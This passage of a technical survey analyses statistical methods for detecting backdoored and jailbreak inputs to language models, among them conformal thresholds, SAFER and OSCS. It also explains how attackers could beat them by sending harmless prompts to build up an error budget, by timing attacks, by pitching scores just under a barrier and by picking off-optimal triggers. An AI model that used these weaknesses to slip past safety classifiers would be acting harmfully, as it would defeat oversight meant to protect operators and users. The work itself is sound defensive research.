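where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This share is largest when γ points in the same direction as θ, so the most effective trigger is γ* = *c*θ/‖θ‖. A defender who can read the classifier's weights can therefore work out the trigger. Triggered inputs have the same distribution as benign ones, shifted by γ*. With both distributions known, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical theorem on hypothesis tests, states that the best rule compares their likelihoods. Here that comes down to the score γ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*z*, which measures how far the input has moved along one particular direction.

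Even this optimal score can miss most attacks, because its detection rate depends on the size of the shift relative to the natural variation of benign inputs. With a 5% false rejection rate, the best possible detector catches 26% of attacks if the shift is one standard deviation along the score, and 91% if it is three.

The result also depends on the attacker using the most effective trigger. An attacker who accepts a slightly lower success rate can choose a different direction, and the defender will then calculate the wrong trigger. The optimality result doesn't apply to the score that Xian and colleagues use in practice, because the Mahalanobis distance counts movement in all directions, while the optimal score counts it in only one. They present the practical score as a proxy and support it with experiments.

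### Default thresholds and paraphrases

Commercial detectors usually come with a default threshold, but a developer who relies on it can't know in advance what fraction of benign prompts the detector will reject. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five production classifiers from different vendors, including OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4, on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. The rates for ordinary traffic are probably lower, because the prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

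Punjabi proposes a threshold for each prompt, calibrated on paraphrases. This assumes that a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, because harmless rewording shouldn't systematically change the score. A test of this kind scores the prompt together with *m* paraphrases and rejects the prompt if its score ranks near the top. The proof is the same rank argument as before, with the paraphrases as the calibration set.

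A small *m* limits how low the false rejection rate can be set. The prompt can't rank higher than first out of *m* + 1, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*m* + 1). With nine paraphrases, a detector that rejects only first-ranked prompts still rejects 10% of benign ones, and a detector with a lower target can't reject anything. A 5% target requires 19 paraphrases of every prompt a user sends, and a 1% target requires 99.

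After calibration, the classifiers rejected 11% to 23% of benign content, and in one case the rate fell by a factor of 7.7. If the target was 10%, a rate of 23% would mean that some prompts and their paraphrases weren't exchangeable. For example, if a program paraphrased the prompts in a blander style, the originals would score higher.

Detection fell much further. On JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests, the classifiers caught between 36% and 100% of attacks at their default thresholds, but between 10% and 42% after calibration. Llama Guard 4 caught 42%. The other four caught 10% to 14%, about the same rate at which they rejected harmless prompts, which Punjabi describes as near the structural floor.

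The design of the per-prompt test may explain much of the fall in detection. If rewording a jailbreak produces another jailbreak that looks equally suspicious, the original is no more likely to rank first than any of its paraphrases, and the detector catches it no more often than chance. An attack looks more suspicious than its paraphrases only if rewording breaks it, as it would break an optimised string of characters. The fall in detection therefore doesn't show that the classifiers' scores are worthless, and a single threshold for all prompts might work better with the same scores.

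Punjabi also offers a split-conformal variant that is easier to deploy, but counting paraphrases of the same prompt as separate calibration inputs can make it reject too many benign prompts. Suppose a team writes nine paraphrases of each of 150 benign prompts and counts all 1,350 separately. In the extreme case, all paraphrases of a prompt get the same score. A new benign prompt then has a 1/151 (0.66%) chance of getting a more extreme score than every calibration input, but its p-value when it does is 1/1,351 (0.07%). With a target of 0.1%, the team would reject almost seven times as many benign prompts as it intended. Keeping one paraphrase per prompt avoids the error and leaves 150 calibration inputs, which is enough for the marginal bound at 1% but not for 95% confidence.

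### Attacks at a calibrated threshold

A bound on false rejections doesn't limit how many attacks a detector misses, and Bista and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee a detection rate. In their tests with Claude Sonnet 4, an ordinary threshold tuned on validation data rejected 4% of legitimate emails, against a target of 1%. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of malicious emails that got through rose from 6% to 12.5%.

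The bound therefore has to be accompanied by a miss rate measured on test attacks at the calibrated threshold, because the default threshold may be far from it. Monitoring false rejections won't reveal that a detector is missing attacks, and may even hide it. Suppose a team takes 999 inputs from live traffic as its calibration set, sets a 1% target for false rejections, and overlooks 20 attacks among the inputs. Its detector scores every attack above every benign input. The threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, which belongs to one of the overlooked attacks. The detector then rejects no benign inputs, which meets the target, but accepts 52% of new attacks of the same kind.

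## Limiting the malicious share of accepted inputs in a batch

SAFER, the method of Hu and colleagues, limits the FAR without any examples of attacks. It uses the unlabelled batch of inputs awaiting a decision. The batch includes whatever attacks are currently arriving, so it has more high scores than benign traffic alone would produce. SAFER uses this excess to estimate each input's benign probability, the chance that an input with that score is benign. It then accepts as many inputs as it can while keeping their average chance of being malicious at or below the target α.

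Statisticians call this kind of error rate the false nondiscovery rate, because accepting an attack means failing to discover it. *Large-scale adaptive multiple testing for sequential data* (2023) gives a rule that controls both this rate and the false discovery rate. The rule requires knowing the joint distribution of the data, whereas SAFER has to estimate the quantities it uses.

The SAFER paper uses two scores. A high value of one suggests a malicious input, while a high value of the other suggests a benign one. The paper also writes the benign share as both π₀ and π_c. Here, as before, a higher score *s* is more suspicious, and π₀ = 1 − π is the benign share of the batch.

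### The procedure

1. Score *n*₀ benign calibration inputs and the *n*₁ inputs in the batch.
2. Compute a conformal p-value for each batch input by ranking it among the benign calibration scores.
3. Count the batch inputs with p-values above a cut-off λ and estimate the benign share as

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\#\{j : p_j > \lambda\}}{(1-\lambda)\,n_1}$$

4. Estimate the density of the calibration scores, *f*₀, and of the batch scores, *f*, and compute the benign probability at each score:

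$$\hat L(s) = \hat\pi_0\,\frac{\hat f_0(s)}{\hat f(s)}$$

5. Sort the batch from the highest benign probability to the lowest, and accept the longest run from the top whose average of 1 − L̂ is at most α.

Step 3 works because the p-values of benign inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, a tenth of benign inputs, the most ordinary-looking ones, have p-values above the cut-off. Under the separation assumption, no attack has a p-value that high. If 80 of the 1,000 inputs in a batch have p-values above 0.9, the batch contains about 800 benign inputs, and the estimated benign share is 80%.

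Step 4 is easiest to follow with histograms. Suppose a narrow range of scores contains 5% of the calibration inputs and 8% of the batch, or 80 inputs. About 40 of those 80 should be benign, since 5% of the batch's 800 benign inputs is 40. The probability that an input in this range is benign is 0.80 × 0.05/0.08, or 50%.

Hu and colleagues combine the procedure with two scoring functions, a Mahalanobis distance and BadActs. BadActs records the range of each of the model's internal activations on benign text, within three standard deviations of the mean, and counts how many activations fall outside their range on a new input. Both scores must be fitted to benign data, so Hu and colleagues fit them on half of the calibration set and calibrate on the other half, which keeps the p-values valid.

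If the probabilities are correct, no rule based on the same scores accepts more benign inputs on average at the same FAR than one that accepts inputs in order of benign probability, highest first. *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) proves the corresponding result for multiple testing, where ranking hypotheses by their probability of being null yields the most discoveries at a given marginal false discovery rate. Null hypotheses correspond to malicious inputs, and discoveries correspond to accepted inputs.

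### Six inputs and a 10% target

Suppose a batch contains six inputs with the benign probabilities below and the target is 10%.

| Input | Benign probability | Chance of error | Average error of this input and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 30% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 0.30 | 70% | 19.7% |

SAFER accepts the first five inputs, including one with a 30% chance of being malicious. The average chance stays below 10% only because the other four are much less likely to be malicious. The chance that at least one of the five is malicious is 42%.

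Whether SAFER accepts an input can depend as much on the rest of the batch as on the input's own score. If the batch also contained seven more inputs with a benign probability of 0.99, and the other probabilities stayed the same, SAFER would accept all thirteen, including the sixth input, which is probably an attack. The average error would be 9.6%.

In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) found the same pattern with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In some simulations with a false discovery rate of at most 5%, the last discovery on the list was false more than 30% of the time. They argue for judging each discovery by its own costs and benefits. Suppose one accepted attack does as much harm as nine accepted benign inputs do good. Accepting an input is then worthwhile only if its chance of being malicious is below 10%. Measured in accepted benign inputs, the expected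 net benefit of the first four inputs is 3.82 − 9 × 0.18 = 2.2. Adding the fifth reduces this to 0.2.

If an accepted attack is 999 times as harmful as a benign input is useful, the break-even point is a 0.1% chance that an input is malicious, and the operator should reject all six. An operator can apply such a cut-off directly to SAFER's benign probabilities. However, Soloff and colleagues know of no finite-sample guarantee for procedures that estimate these probabilities from data. Their own procedure has one, but using it to limit accepted attacks would require p-values calibrated on known attacks.

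### The theorem

The theorem of Hu and colleagues states that

$$\mathrm{FAR} \;\le\; \alpha \;+\; C_1\, n_0^{-\frac{\beta_1}{2(1+\beta_1)}}\sqrt{\log n_0} \;+\; C_2\, n_1^{-\frac{\beta_2}{2(1+\beta_2)}}\sqrt{\log n_1}$$

for sufficiently large samples. The constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the unknown score distributions. The exponents β₁ and β₂ describe how smooth the benign and batch densities are. A density has exponent β if moving a small distance *h* along the score axis changes it by at most a constant times *h*^β. For the smoothest densities in the theorem, β is 1.

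The separation assumption is the one that matters, but besides smoothness the proof also needs scores within a bounded range and densities that stay above some positive minimum, because step 4 divides by an estimated density. Normal distributions have no such minimum, since their tails approach zero. A detector that separated attacks perfectly would also break the condition, because no benign inputs would have the scores that attacks receive. This does no harm in practice, as the benign probability at those scores is zero.

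The proof first expresses the FAR in terms of *L*, the true probability that an input with a given score is benign. Such an input is malicious with probability 1 − *L*. Because SAFER accepts inputs based only on their scores, the FAR equals the expected average of 1 − *L* over the accepted inputs. Step 5 keeps the average of 1 − L̂ at or below α, so the FAR can exceed α by at most the expected average gap between *L* and L̂ among accepted inputs. That gap is at most the largest gap at any score.

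That gap comes from errors in the two density estimates and the estimated benign share. In the proof, the densities are estimated by averaging histograms. Wide bins blur the true shape and narrow bins contain too few scores, so the error terms in the theorem come from the bin width that best balances the two problems. The error in the benign share shrinks faster, roughly as one over the square root of the sample sizes, but only if no attack has a p-value above λ. The estimates can be worse than this with probability at most 1/*n*₀ + 2/*n*₁, which the proof adds to the bound.

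The error terms shrink slowly as the number of inputs grows. With β and both constants set to 1, purely for illustration, they would add 93 percentage points to the target for 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000. With a million of each, they would still add 23 points, and each term would fall to one point only at about 60 billion inputs. The slow rate is partly due to the proof, because a sharper inequality for the histograms would give a faster one. Only experiments can show how close SAFER gets to its target with a few thousand inputs.

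### When attacks look ordinary

No amount of data determines the benign share without some assumption about attacks. Das (2024) describes this problem for multiple testing in general in *Estimation of Proportion of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence*. Suppose 20% of a batch is malicious and three in ten attacks score exactly as benign inputs do. The scores then have the same distribution as in a batch where only 14% is malicious and no attacks imitate benign inputs. The separation assumption rules out the first case. Das notes that the statistician Bradley Efron resolved the ambiguity similarly, by assuming a range of values that only null cases can take.

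The estimator in step 3 is a standard one, usually named after Storey. *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (2022) describes it as usually biased upwards, and unbiased if no p-value from a non-null case can exceed the cut-off. For a detector, the non-null cases are attacks. If a fraction *q* of them have p-values above λ, step 3 counts them as benign and scales them up along with the rest, so the estimate is on average

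$$\pi_0 + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,q}{1-\lambda}$$

With a true benign share of 80% and λ at 0.9, each percentage point of *q* raises the estimated share by two points. If *q* is 5%, the estimate is 90%. If attacks have the same score distribution as benign inputs, *q* is 10% and the estimate is 100%. *f*₀ and *f* are then equal, so every input gets a benign probability of 1. SAFER accepts the whole batch, and the FAR is 20%.

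*Multiple testing with discrete data* (2014) derives the same bias and points out that reducing it requires information about the p-values of non-null cases. For SAFER, this means information about attacks, which the method is designed to work without.

In ordinary multiple testing, overestimating the share of true null hypotheses does little damage, because it makes a procedure report fewer discoveries. *Estimating the proportion of true null hypotheses with application in microarray data* (2019) therefore favors overestimating this share over underestimating it. In SAFER, however, overestimating the benign share is dangerous because it makes the procedure accept more inputs.

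The error can lead SAFER to accept every input even before the estimate reaches 100%. The benign probabilities average π̂₀ over the batch, because the density ratio in step 4 only redistributes the estimated benign inputs among the scores. The average estimated chance that an input is malicious is therefore 1 − π̂₀, and SAFER accepts the whole batch if this is at most α. With a 10% target, that happens when the estimate reaches 90%, or when 5% of attacks look ordinary.

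In this calculation, overestimating the benign share can push some benign probabilities above 100%. Capping them at 100% limits the damage. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains 200 attacks, with 5% of the attacks spread over the most ordinary tenth of benign scores and the other 95% over the most suspicious tenth. With capping, SAFER accepts 858 inputs, of which about 100 are attacks, so the FAR is 11.7% rather than the 20% it would be without capping. Capping makes no difference if attacks have exactly the same scores as benign inputs.

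### Noise in the estimated benign share

Even when the separation assumption holds, a high λ makes the estimate noisy because it relies on few inputs. With a benign share of 80%, λ at 0.9, 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so roughly one batch in five would yield an estimate of 90% or more. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces the standard error to 4 points, but the separation assumption then requires that no attack score in the same range as the more ordinary half of benign inputs.

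*Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023) gives an example in which the estimate falls as λ grows, then rises past 100%. Choosing λ from the data is possible, but the paper cites evidence that the resulting estimates may be too low. For SAFER, low estimates would err on the safe side but cause more false rejections. Hu and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and found that the FAR stayed below the target when λ was 0.4 or higher.

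They also tested the separation assumption by measuring what share of backdoored inputs scored in the range reserved for benign ones. Across 72 combinations of dataset, attack, model and score, this share was usually zero and exceeded 0.7% only once. A share of 0.7% would raise the estimated benign share by only 1.4 points. The exception was 6.4%, for the BadActs score on the Pythia-1B model, with hate-speech data and a trigger based on writing style. For that case, the bias formula predicts an estimated benign share of about 93%, high enough for the uncapped procedure to accept every input. But the reported FAR was only 11.4%, with 70% of benign inputs accepted, so the formula does not fully describe this result.

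In a simulation, Hu and colleagues drew benign and malicious scores from two normal distributions with the same spread and moved the distributions closer together. The last column of the table gives the share of benign inputs that a threshold could accept at a FAR of exactly 10% if both distributions were known and 20% of inputs were malicious.

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Attacks in the reserved range | FAR | Benign inputs accepted | Best possible at 10% FAR |
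|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0% | 5.4% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 7.4% | 73% | 97% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 11.6% | 58% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 16.6% | 61% | 19% |

SAFER meets the target when scores are well separated, but it rejects many benign inputs that it could safely accept. It accepts far too many inputs when scores are poorly separated. At a separation of half a standard deviation, a detector that met the target could accept only about a fifth of benign inputs, whereas SAFER accepted three-fifths and missed the target by 6.6 points. Only 3.7% of attacks were in the reserved range, so a defender who checked the assumption on a few dozen known attacks could easily see none there.

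Individual runs also differed widely from these averages. At a distance of two standard deviations, the share of benign inputs accepted had a standard deviation of 28 points across runs. Noise in the estimated benign share is a likely cause, since a small change in the estimate can move the stopping point a long way down the sorted list.

### Results on text classifiers

The main experiments used Yelp reviews, AG News articles and HSOL, a collection of hateful and offensive posts. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and Pythia-1B, each trained to sort texts into two or four categories. The triggers in the four attacks were rare words, a fixed sentence, a writing style and a grammatical pattern. Hu and colleagues put a trigger in 20% of the test inputs, set α to 10%, and averaged the results of ten repeats for each of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack.

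| Model | Score | Average FAR | Highest FAR | Combinations above 10% | Average power | Lowest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Mahalanobis | 6.5% | 10.8% | 1 of 12 | 85% | 55.5% |
| BERT | BadActs | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3 of 12 | 98% | 91.6% |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis | 7.1% | 11.2% | 3 of 12 | 86% | 72.8% |
| RoBERTa | BadActs | 8.8% | 11.4% | 6 of 12 | 99% | 95.0% |
| Pythia-1B | Mahalanobis | 4.7% | 10.8% | 2 of 12 | 89% | 42.6% |
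| Pythia-1B | BadActs | 7.2% | 11.4% | 1 of 12 | 91% | 57.4% |

Power is the share of benign inputs that SAFER accepts. The FAR exceeded the target in 16 of the 72 combinations, but never by more than 1.7 percentage points, which an asymptotic guarantee allows. On BERT, SAFER stayed within 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations with one score and nine with the other. No other detector in the comparison did so in more than two.

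Power was lowest, at 42.6% on Pythia-1B and 55.5% on BERT, when SAFER used the Mahalanobis score on HSOL with the writing-style trigger. In both cases it rejected about half of the benign posts or more, and its FAR was still 10.8%. Choosing a better stopping point can't prevent this if the score hardly separates the attack from ordinary text.

A detector can meet a 10% FAR target while missing 44% of attacks if 20% of inputs are malicious and it accepts nearly all benign ones. On AG News with a rare-word trigger, SAFER with BadActs accepted 99.5% of benign inputs on BERT and had a FAR of 11.2%, which implies that it also accepted about half of the triggered inputs. If outcomes were independent, an attacker who could send each input twice would usually succeed at least once.

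The results tables also include Xian and colleagues' rule, labeled SCM. With the Mahalanobis score, its FAR on the same articles and trigger is 20.8%, which is the worst case from the earlier formula, where a detector catches no attacks. SAFER does better there because it uses the whole batch, where the excess of moderately high scores is detectable even if few of them pass the 95th percentile of benign scores.

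The simpler rule, SCM, can be better when a score separates attacks from benign inputs well. With Pythia-1B, Yelp reviews and the Mahalanobis score, SCM had a FAR of 0.0% for all four attacks and accepted 98% to 99.5% of benign inputs. Although SAFER's 10% target left room for errors, it accepted only 84% to 98% of benign inputs with the same score, and its FAR was at most 0.2%.

Hu and colleagues also raised the malicious share to 40% and 60%, using Yelp reviews and BERT. With the Mahalanobis score, SAFER's FAR was at most 7%, and it accepted 73% to 89% of benign inputs. With BadActs, its FAR was at most 10% at the 40% share but reached 14% at the 60% share for the writing-style trigger, although the paper describes the FAR as consistently below the threshold. SCM with the Mahalanobis score had a FAR of 40% at the 40% share and 60% at the 60% share, again the worst case.

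For the writing-style trigger, SAFER became stricter as attacks became more common. The BERT results imply that its miss rate with BadActs fell from 18% when a fifth of inputs were malicious to 14% and then 10%. The FAR rose anyway, from 4.5% to 9% and 14%, because there were so many more attacks. (The paper's chart is misleading on this comparison, since its panel for a 20% share matches the RoBERTa results instead.)

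Sample size affected the spread of the FAR more than its average. In tests on AG News with calibration sets and batches of 500 to 2,000 inputs each, the average FAR with the Mahalanobis score ranged from 6.0% to 11.8%. With 500 inputs in each, the average was 10.2% and the standard deviation across repeats was 5.8 points, so a FAR of 16% would not be unusual. Increasing the calibration set to 2,000 inputs cut the standard deviation to 3.1 points.

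### Malicious shares in chat traffic

All of these experiments differ greatly from a chat service. The models choose between a few fixed categories, and the largest has a billion parameters. The triggers make a classifier pick the wrong category, which is different from making a chatbot write something it would normally refuse. The experiments also did not include jailbreaks. SAFER could use a jailbreak detector's scores, but someone would first have to check whether jailbreak scores fall outside the most ordinary tenth of benign scores.

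The malicious shares are even further from those in ordinary chat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That figure includes false alarms, leaves out missed attacks and covers only one group of topics, so it isn't a malicious share. But it is 1/400 of the 20% in SAFER's main tests.

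*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses a much broader count and reports a higher figure, classifying about 5% of 2.2 million conversations as attempted or successful jailbreaks. It counts a conversation if an automatic classifier rated the user's side as toxic, whatever the user intended, so it includes plain insults and leaves out politely worded jailbreaks. The data also include conversations from two public hacking events, where participants were trying to break the models.

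Even if 5% of inputs were malicious, a 10% target would allow SAFER to accept every input. If the malicious share were 0.05% and the target were lower, estimating the benign share would be the main obstacle. With λ at 0.9, an operator would need about 72 million benign calibration inputs and a batch of the same size to reduce the standard error of the estimate to 0.05 percentage points, which is as large as the malicious share itself. If one attack in a thousand looked ordinary, that would matter little by comparison.

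Screening traffic first would help somewhat. In an earlier version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier that needed little compute to pass about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. If that tenth contained every attack, a malicious share of 0.05% would rise to 0.5% among the inputs that reached the second classifier. The first classifier would also have to screen the calibration inputs, so that they resembled the benign inputs in the new batch.

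SAFER is better suited to collections where attacks are common and decisions can wait, such as a backlog of reviews from suspicious accounts. It can't decide on any input until the whole batch has arrived, but chat users expect an answer within seconds. *OSCS* adapts the approach to inputs that arrive one at a time.

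## Deciding on each input as it arrives

SAFER can't be used on live traffic because it sorts a whole batch before it accepts anything. *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control*, by Gang, Sun and Wang, describes two further difficulties. The error rate must stay within the target after every decision, not just at the end, and a procedure that uses up its error allowance early may have to stop.

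Most decisions are also irrevocable, because an attacker whose jailbreak prompt gets an answer keeps the answer. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that can withdraw earlier acceptances as more data arrive. This lets it select more candidates while keeping the false discovery rate within the target at every step. The procedure could suit applications where decisions can be reversed, such as a comment filter, since a website can take a comment down.

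*OSCS* (Online Selection with Provable FAR Control for LLM Safety), presented at ICML 2026, is designed for live traffic and accepts or rejects each input as it arrives. Like SAFER, it uses scores from an existing detector and needs no examples of attacks. It estimates the distribution of scores from the stream itself. It bases each decision on the local false discovery rate, which here is the chance that accepting an input with a given score is an error (one minus its benign probability). Its guarantee, like SAFER's, is asymptotic, and it holds under what the paper calls mild conditions.

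### A running budget

The simplest way to select on these chances is to accept an input whenever the average chance of error among all accepted inputs, including the new one, stays at or below the target α. Gang and colleagues build their procedure, SAST, on this rule. The examples here follow SAST, and OSCS may differ in its details. If *e*ₜ is the chance of error for input *t*, the rule accepts the input when

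$$e_t - \alpha \;\le\; \sum_{\text{accepted } i<t} (\alpha - e_i)$$

The right-hand side is a budget. Accepting an input whose chance of error is below α adds the difference to the budget, and accepting one whose chance of error is above α subtracts the difference. The table shows the rule applied to eight inputs with a target of 10%. The budget is in percentage points.

| Input | Chance of error | Change in budget if accepted | Decision | Budget afterwards |
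|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | +6 | Accept | 6 |
| 2 | 18% | −8 | Reject | 6 |
| 3 | 2% | +8 | Accept | 14 |
| 4 | 1% | +9 | Accept | 23 |
| 5 | 30% | −20 | Accept | 3 |
| 6 | 15% | −5 | Reject | 3 |
| 7 | 15% | −5 | Reject | 3 |
| 8 | 3% | +7 | Accept | 10 |

The five accepted inputs have an average chance of error of 8%, so the rule meets its target. But it accepts the fifth input, the most suspicious of the eight, and rejects three safer ones, because the fifth happened to arrive when the budget was full. A batch rule would accept all eight inputs except the fifth, with an average chance of error of 8.3%.

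This waste is called piggybacking, because a bad decision uses budget built up by good ones. SAST limits it with a barrier. It runs the batch rule on recent inputs, finds the lowest chance of error that the batch rule would reject, and rejects any new input at or above that level, however large the budget. With a barrier of 20%, the rule in the example would reject the fifth input and accept the sixth and seventh, so it would accept six inputs instead of five with the same expected number of attacks, 0.4. In a simulation by Gang and colleagues, the barrier left the false discovery rate roughly unchanged and greatly reduced the share of missed discoveries.

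Piggybacking is worse when someone is trying to exploit it. After 10,000 accepted inputs with an average chance of error of 1%, the budget is 90,000 points. An input that is certain to be an attack uses 90 points, so a rule without a barrier would accept the next 1,000 certain attacks in a row without the average since the start exceeding 10%. Attackers could build up the budget themselves by sending ten harmless prompts for each attack.

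A barrier stops attacks that the detector scores as near-certain, but an attacker can still submit attacks that score just below it. The operator can also cap the budget, and the bound still holds because discarding part of the budget only makes the rule stricter. Gang and colleagues mention another option, an error rate with decaying memory, in which old decisions gradually lose weight.

The bound holds for the same reason as SAFER's. If the chances of error are exact, the FAR is their expected average over the accepted inputs, and the rule never lets that average exceed α. Gang and colleagues prove the bound for every point in time. In *Real-Time Selection Under General Constraints via Predictive Inference*, Huo, Lu and colleagues use the same running average in their II-COS method and prove the bound for any rule about when to stop, such as after the hundredth acceptance.

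Both proofs assume that earlier decisions don't influence which inputs are malicious. An attacker breaks this assumption by watching the detector and sending malicious inputs only when the budget is likely to be large. At those moments, inputs with a given score are malicious more often than the estimate implies, so the real FAR can exceed the target even though the running average appears to meet it.

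### Learning the scores while deciding

SAFER computes its benign probability by comparing the density of benign scores with the density of all scores. An online detector can estimate the benign density in advance from a calibration set, but it has to learn the density of all scores from incoming traffic, because that density depends on the current attacks. OSCS does this with recursive kernel density estimation.

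An ordinary kernel density estimate places a small bump on each observed score and averages the bumps. The best width for the bumps shrinks as data accumulate, so the estimator has to redraw all the old bumps whenever the width changes. In the best-known recursive version, which Wolverton and Wagner introduced in 1969, each score gets its own width on arrival and keeps it. The estimate after *n* scores is then

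$$\hat f_n(s) = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat f_{n-1}(s) + \frac{1}{n\,h_n}\,K\!\left(\frac{s-s_n}{h_n}\right)$$

where *s*ₙ is the newest score, *h*ₙ is the width of its bump and *K* is the bump's shape. As *Exponential confidence interval based on the recursive Wolverton-Wagner density estimation* (2021) notes, this removes the need to store past data. A detector can keep the height of the curve at a few hundred points along the score axis and update them with each input.

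Recursive estimators are convenient but lose some accuracy. *Bandwidth Selection for the Wolverton-Wagner Estimator* (2019) cites a proof that the ordinary estimator has a smaller error in large samples if the density is sufficiently smooth and the widths are well chosen. *The stochastic approximation method for the estimation of a multivariate probability density* (2008) recommends recursive estimators for confidence intervals, but the ordinary estimator for estimating a density at a given point, which a benign probability requires.

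The formula also gives every score the same weight, regardless of age. If 1% of the first 19,000 inputs are attacks and then 50% of the next 1,000 are, the estimate reflects an average malicious share of about 3.5%. SAST gives recent observations more weight. For a series of New York taxi passenger counts, Gang and colleagues suggest using only the latest 1,000 observations. Relying more on recent observations makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier.

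### The first few hundred inputs

The density estimate is least accurate at the start, and its errors can favour the attacker. For example, if 5% of traffic is malicious and a narrow range of scores contains 1% of benign inputs and 30% of attacks, then about 2.5% of all inputs fall in this range, and 61% of those are attacks. There is a 29% chance that none of the first 50 inputs falls in the range, which would leave the estimated density there close to zero. The formula for the benign probability divides by that density, so the result would reach its cap of 100%. The detector would then accept the next input in this range as certainly benign and add ten points to the budget.

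If the detector updates the density with the new score before it decides, the estimated benign probability in this example falls to about 48%, much closer to the true 39%. After 500 inputs, about 12 will have landed in the range, so sampling error will typically put the estimate between 30% and 54%, even if the benign share is known exactly.

SAST doesn't have this problem in its original use, anomaly detection. There the known distribution is that of ordinary observations, and a discovery is false if the observation is ordinary. When data are scarce and the estimated density is too low, the estimated chance of a false discovery rises, so SAST makes fewer discoveries. A detector that accepts inputs as benign reverses the roles, because the known distribution is now that of benign inputs. If the estimated density is too low, the detector accepts too many inputs, as SAFER does when it overestimates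 the benign share. The proof that SAST controls its error rate with estimated densities therefore doesn't extend to the FAR without something like the separation assumption.

In their simulations, Gang and colleagues collected 500 observations before making the first decision and updated the estimates every 200 observations. If no earlier data exist, they suggest starting with LOND, an online testing method that uses p-values, and switching to SAST later. Starting with LOND doesn't help a defender without attack examples, because p-values for accepting inputs have to be calibrated on known attacks. Such a defender could use a fixed threshold set on benign data until there are enough observations to estimate the density, but that threshold limits only false rejections.

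OSCS reports that it controlled the FAR in tests on backdoors and jailbreaks. Its accompanying code, *OSCS*, runs streams of 20,000 inputs from AG News, Yelp or HSOL, with the same four types of backdoor trigger and the same two scores as SAFER. The code's instructions list no jailbreak configuration, so repeating the jailbreak tests takes extra work. A FAR measured at the end of such a long stream is also a poor measure of the FAR near the start. If the detector accepted 15,000 inputs, and attacks made up 40% of the first 500 accepted and 8% of the rest, the overall FAR would be 9.1%, which is within a 10% target.

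### Online false discovery rate methods

Statisticians have developed many other methods for controlling false discoveries in a stream. As in a batch, these methods bound the FAR only if the null hypothesis is "this input is malicious". If the null is "this input is benign", they bound the share of alarms that are false.

LOND makes the difference easy to see. It compares the *i*-th p-value with a test level that grows with the number of earlier discoveries, *D*. In the notation of *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), the level is

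$$\alpha_i = \beta_i\,(D_{i-1}+1), \qquad \sum_{i} \beta_i = \alpha$$

Since the β's have a finite sum, the test level goes to zero for any steadily declining sequence, even if every test is a discovery. With 999 calibration inputs, a conformal p-value can't be below 0.001. For a 10% target and β's proportional to 1/*i*², the test level falls below 0.001 by the 61st input, and LOND makes no more discoveries from then on.

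If the null is "malicious", the detector then rejects all further traffic, which is safe but useless. If the null is "benign", the detector raises no more alarms and accepts every later attack. The false discovery rate stays within the target in both cases. Using a sequence that declines more slowly, or a larger calibration set, only delays this behavior.

Ma, Zou and Liu (2025), in *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generalise LOND to g-LOND, which controls the false discovery rate however the p-values depend on each other. This is useful against attackers who send many variations of one prompt. LOND's earlier correction for dependence divides the *i*-th level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i*, which is about 7.5 at the thousandth input. Ma and colleagues also prove that the false positive rate converges to zero for a family of score distributions similar to the normal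 distribution. g-LOND would bound the FAR only if the null were that the input comes from outside the ordinary data, with p-values calibrated on attacks. Outlier tests more commonly take the null to be that the input is ordinary.

### Labels that arrive after the decision

Alpha-investing methods avoid LOND's decline by adding to the error allowance for later tests after each discovery. One of them, LORD++, keeps the sum of all test levels so far, divided by the number of discoveries, at or below α. This sum counts every test as if its null were true, which means assuming every input is an attack when the null is "malicious".

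*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reduces this overcounting with a method called GAIF. Once a reviewer confirms that an input was benign, GAIF takes its test level out of the sum and makes it available for later tests. Labels may come for all inputs or only for the accepted ones, immediately or after a delay. An input without a label stays in the sum. For conformal p-values, Lu and colleagues keep updating the calibration set and prove a finite-sample bound on the marginal false discovery rate, which is the ratio of two averages.

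Suppose the FAR target is 10%, 20% of traffic is malicious, and the score is good enough that the detector accepts every benign input throughout. LORD++ settles at a test level of about 8%, so it accepts 8% of attacks and its FAR is only 2%. If reviewers label every accepted input, GAIF settles at a level of 44% and its FAR reaches the 10% target. Feedback does harm here, because the detector already accepted every benign input and the higher level only admits more attacks. Feedback helps when benign and malicious scores overlap and a stricter level would reject many benign inputs. An operator can also set a lower target, since the labels show the actual FAR.

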